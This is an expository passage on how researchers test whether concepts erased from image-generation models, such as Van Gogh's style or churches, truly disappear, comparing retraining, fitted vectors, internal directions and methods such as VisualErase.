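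Human judgements from a separate sample are more encouraging for the audit. Three raters looked for a recognisable cat in the requested scene, and 10 of 20 images passed with the selected direction, compared with 1 of 20 with a random one. A pilot on FLUX was inconclusive. The erased concept, English springer, reappeared in 11 of 48 images with selected directions and in 8 with random ones.

Detection also sometimes overstates how well the concept returned. The detector could respond to cat fur in an image with no cat. Some recovered bicycles appeared as repeated frames that crowded out the person in the prompt.

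### Retraining the edited model

If brief retraining brings an object back, the edit may have left most of the machinery for drawing it intact. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, tested this with ESD and UCE on ten objects. One kind of retraining reversed ESD's objective and pushed the model towards the concept. The other showed it a small set of pictures of the erased object. A classifier then measured how often the object appeared:

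| Erasure method | Before erasure | After erasure | After reversed training | After training on pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9% | 0.5% | 76.7% | 47.0% |
| UCE | 74.9% | 11.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |

Liu and Zhang infer that the methods suppress a concept without eliminating the model's ability to draw it. That may be right, but training on pictures also teaches the model new information. Retraining a model edited with UCE raised recognition of chain saws to 98.5%, well above the original model's 77.3%. The problem is clearer with styles such as Caravaggio's. On a CLIP-based score of similarity to his work, the original model got 0.226, the model edited with ESD got 0.099, and the retrained one got 0.971. A model that only regained what it had lost should have ended near 0.226, so much of the increase probably came from the new pictures.

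Reversed training fits the idea of a dormant ability better, because it brought ESD's average style score back to 0.217, almost the original 0.219. But the formula for its training target appears to use predictions from the original model, although the discussion attributes the signal to the edited model. If the original model supplied the target, it was in effect teaching the edited one, and the result doesn't show how much the edited model had kept.

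When an edited model is retrained on the object, the obvious comparison is a model that never learned the object and is retrained in the same way. For a large image generator, that would require training a new model from scratch on data with the object filtered out. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison in networks small enough to inspect directly.

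Kodama and colleagues trained two-layer networks to tell whether a list of true-or-false variables satisfies a formula such as "(A and B and C and D) or (E and F and G and H)". Each bracketed group, called a clause, stands for a concept, and the first layer's weights show which variables the network has grouped together. They erased a clause with gradient ascent, a task vector or *distillation*, in which a new network learns to imitate the old one from data that leaves the clause out, so it never learns the clause.

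They then retrained each network for up to 60 epochs and counted the clause as recovered once the network detected it in 80% of the cases where it was true. The table gives the share of runs that recovered it and the median number of epochs:

| Erasure | Retrained on the erased clause | Retrained only on other clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 100%, 7 epochs | 46%, 37 epochs |
| Task vector | 100%, 10 epochs | 83%, 14 epochs |
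| Distillation | 100%, 17 epochs | 0% |

Every network learned the clause when trained on examples of it, including the one that had never encountered it before. Recovery after such retraining is therefore not enough to show that a network had retained the clause. The speed of recovery is informative, since the networks that had once learned the clause needed 7 or 10 epochs, compared with 17 for the one that had not.

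Retraining on the other clauses gives stronger evidence because the data contain no example of the erased clause, so if it comes back, the information must have been in the weights. Both gradient ascent and the task vector had barely changed the direction of the weights, and retraining moved them mostly back along the path of the edit. Kodama and colleagues cite an earlier study in which retraining on unrelated data also revived erased concepts in text-to-image models.

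Gradient ascent seemed the most thorough method in Lu and colleagues' tests, but in Kodama and colleagues' tests it left the clause recoverable in almost half of the runs. The strength of the edit may explain the difference, since Kodama and colleagues chose settings that preserved the other clauses, whereas gradient ascent in the image generator severely damaged unrelated concepts. The technique can evidently hide a concept when applied gently and do much more to remove it when applied strongly.

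### When the test supplies the concept

Probes of representations avoid part of this difficulty. Researchers score a gender probe on biographies left out of its training, and the probe can beat guessing only if the biographies' vectors contain information about gender. In a test of an image generator, researchers look for an image of the concept itself, such as a church. If a church appears, it may have come from the edited model, the test or both.

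Lu and colleagues added a test to their project page. They train a small classifier to recognise the concept in half-finished images, then use it to steer the edited model towards images the classifier accepts. This revealed traces of the concept in models that had withstood other tests. But the classifier has learned what the concept looks like and passes some of that information to the model at every step, so the traces may come partly from the classifier.

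The tests differ in how much they supply, and each needs its own comparison:

| Test | What it supplies | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampler with an ordinary prompt | The concept's name | The same sampler in a model that never learned the concept |
| Fitted word vector | Information about the concept, used to fit the vector | A vector fitted for an object that the original model couldn't draw |
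| Half-finished image | The original model's layout | The same image finished by a model without the concept |
| Internal direction | The original model's response to the concept | Random directions, another concept's direction, and prompts that omit the concept |
| Retraining on pictures | Examples of the concept | The same retraining in a model that never learned the concept |
| Retraining on other data | No examples of the concept | The same retraining after distillation without the concept |

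The second comparison is practical even for large models. A researcher could photograph an invented toy, fit a word vector to the photographs and see how often the edited model draws the toy from that vector. If the toy's vector worked 60% of the time and a vector for the erased church worked 71% of the time, most of the church result would reflect only the model's ability to draw new things from a good description. If the toy's vector worked 5% of the time, the case that the model still had the concept of the church would be much stronger.

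In Shi and colleagues' audit, random features and features of other concepts rarely produced the erased object, so the recovery wasn't a side effect of disturbing the network. But the selected direction could also produce the concept when the prompt didn't mention it, so the direction carries the concept's content as well as helping the edited model respond to its name. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the edited model might be building the object from what the direction supplies, and they leave open how much information the model retained.

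A model may also assemble an erased concept from parts. If an edit removes churches but leaves towers, arched windows and crosses, a text vector could describe a building that has all three. The erasure has then failed for an owner who wants no churches in the output, but the image is only weak evidence that the weights still store churches as such.

### What a failed recovery shows

When a test fails to recover an erased concept, it shows only that the inputs, directions and strengths the researcher tried don't bring it back. *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied seven recovery tests to models from which various methods had erased Van Gogh's style. When the erasure method was STEREO, five tests that searched for prompts or text vectors never recovered the style, and a sixth recovered it in 4% of cases. The seventh, TINA+, which uses no text and works backwards from an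 image, recovered it in 46%.

A small sample can also miss a weak remaining ability. If a model still produced Van Gogh's style 6% of the time, a set of 50 independent images would contain none in that style about once in 22 attempts.

If a fitted word vector can't make an edited model draw a church, the researcher should check whether the same procedure can find a vector for a concept that wasn't erased, such as a truck. Failure on both would point to a weak search or a damaged model. Retraining results also need careful interpretation. In Kodama and colleagues' experiments with small networks, a distilled network learned the erased clause in 17 epochs when retrained on it alone, but failed to learn it within 60 when retrained on all the clauses together. Because the distilled network had never learned the clause, that failure shows how hard the clause was to add to its new weights, not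 how much of it the network had kept.

A definition of removal can also be too strict. Liu and Zhang say that a concept isn't gone if a small change to the weights and the prompt gives it any probability above zero. Lu and colleagues sketch a proof that added noise gives an erased concept a positive probability, but the proof assumes that the edited model retains traces of the concept. Random noise can in principle produce any picture, so even a model that was never trained on pictures of churches has some chance of producing one. A positive probability therefore can't distinguish an erased concept from one that the model never learned. The useful measure is how much more often the edited model produces the concept than a model that never learned it.

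### Sturdier removal and its cost

VisualErase tries to change how the model handles images of the concept, with or without a prompt. Xiang and colleagues pair each picture in Van Gogh's style with an edited copy that shows the same scene realistically. They add noise to the stylized picture and train the model to recover the realistic one.

The training target follows from how diffusion models mix images and noise. If z is the original picture in compressed form, z′ is its edited copy and ε is the noise, the half-finished image is x = αz + σε. The model should therefore predict the noise

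(x − αz′)/σ.

With α = 0.8, σ = 0.6, z = 2, z′ = 1 and ε = 0.5, the half-finished image is 1.9. Predicting the true noise, 0.5, would recover the original value, 2. The new target, (1.9 − 0.8)/0.6 ≈ 1.83, gives 1, the value in the edited copy.

The method applies this target to two predictions, one made with the picture's prompt and one made with an empty prompt. A third part of the training keeps the model's behaviour on the edited copies close to that of the original model. Xiang and colleagues added these parts in stages and measured the results with TINA+ and with FID, for which lower is better:

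| Training | Style recovered by TINA+ | FID |
|---|---|---|
| With the prompt only | 66% | 16.0 |
| With the empty prompt only | 2% | 25.3 |
| Both | 0% | 22.0 |
| Both, plus preservation | 0% | 14.7 |

These results are what we would expect from the distinction between avoidance and removal. The style was still recoverable when only the prompted prediction was changed, while changing the unprompted prediction made the style much harder to recover but damaged other images. The preservation step repaired most of the measured damage. For comparison, the unedited model's FID was 14.0.

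The choice of weights also mattered. When Xiang and colleagues used the full objective but trained only the cross-attention key and value matrices, TINA+ still recovered the style in 46% of cases. UCE edits the same matrices, so it may be limited to avoidance no matter how well its user chooses the replacements.

When VisualErase trained all the attention layers, the model showed no recognisable Van Gogh style under ordinary prompts or any of the seven tests. That is the strongest result for a style among the methods compared, but the training closely resembles TINA+, the hardest test. TINA+ uses an empty prompt to search for a path to an image in the erased style, and VisualErase trains the model, also with an empty prompt, to turn such images into realistic ones. None of the seven tests retrains the model or adds a direction inside it, so the model might still respond to Van Gogh's brushwork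 in order to steer away from it, which would be a deeper form of avoidance.

The effect on neighbouring styles is also uncertain. The FID of 14.7 comes from 30,000 prompts for everyday scenes, so it is weak evidence of whether the model can still paint like Monet. In Xiang and colleagues' experiment, erasing Van Gogh with STEREO raised FID only from 14.0 to 15.8. But in Lu and colleagues' tests, where most of the erased concepts were objects, STEREO left accuracy on unrelated concepts at 52.8%, compared with 75.0% for UCE. The two STEREO results aren't directly comparable because the erased concepts differ, but they show that a modest change in FID doesn't guarantee that the model can still generate individual concepts.

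Related concepts need separate tests because erasure may damage them while leaving unrelated ones intact. When Bui and colleagues erased a breed of spaniel, the edit damaged other dogs but not unrelated concepts. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 benchmark, EMMA, that checks whether edited models can still draw concepts that look like the erased one.

Even with such a benchmark, someone has to decide which losses count as damage. Lu and colleagues ask whether erasing Van Gogh's style should also erase the related style of Edvard Munch, and whether erasing Munch's should affect Van Gogh's. Current methods don't give users that much control over which related concepts are affected.
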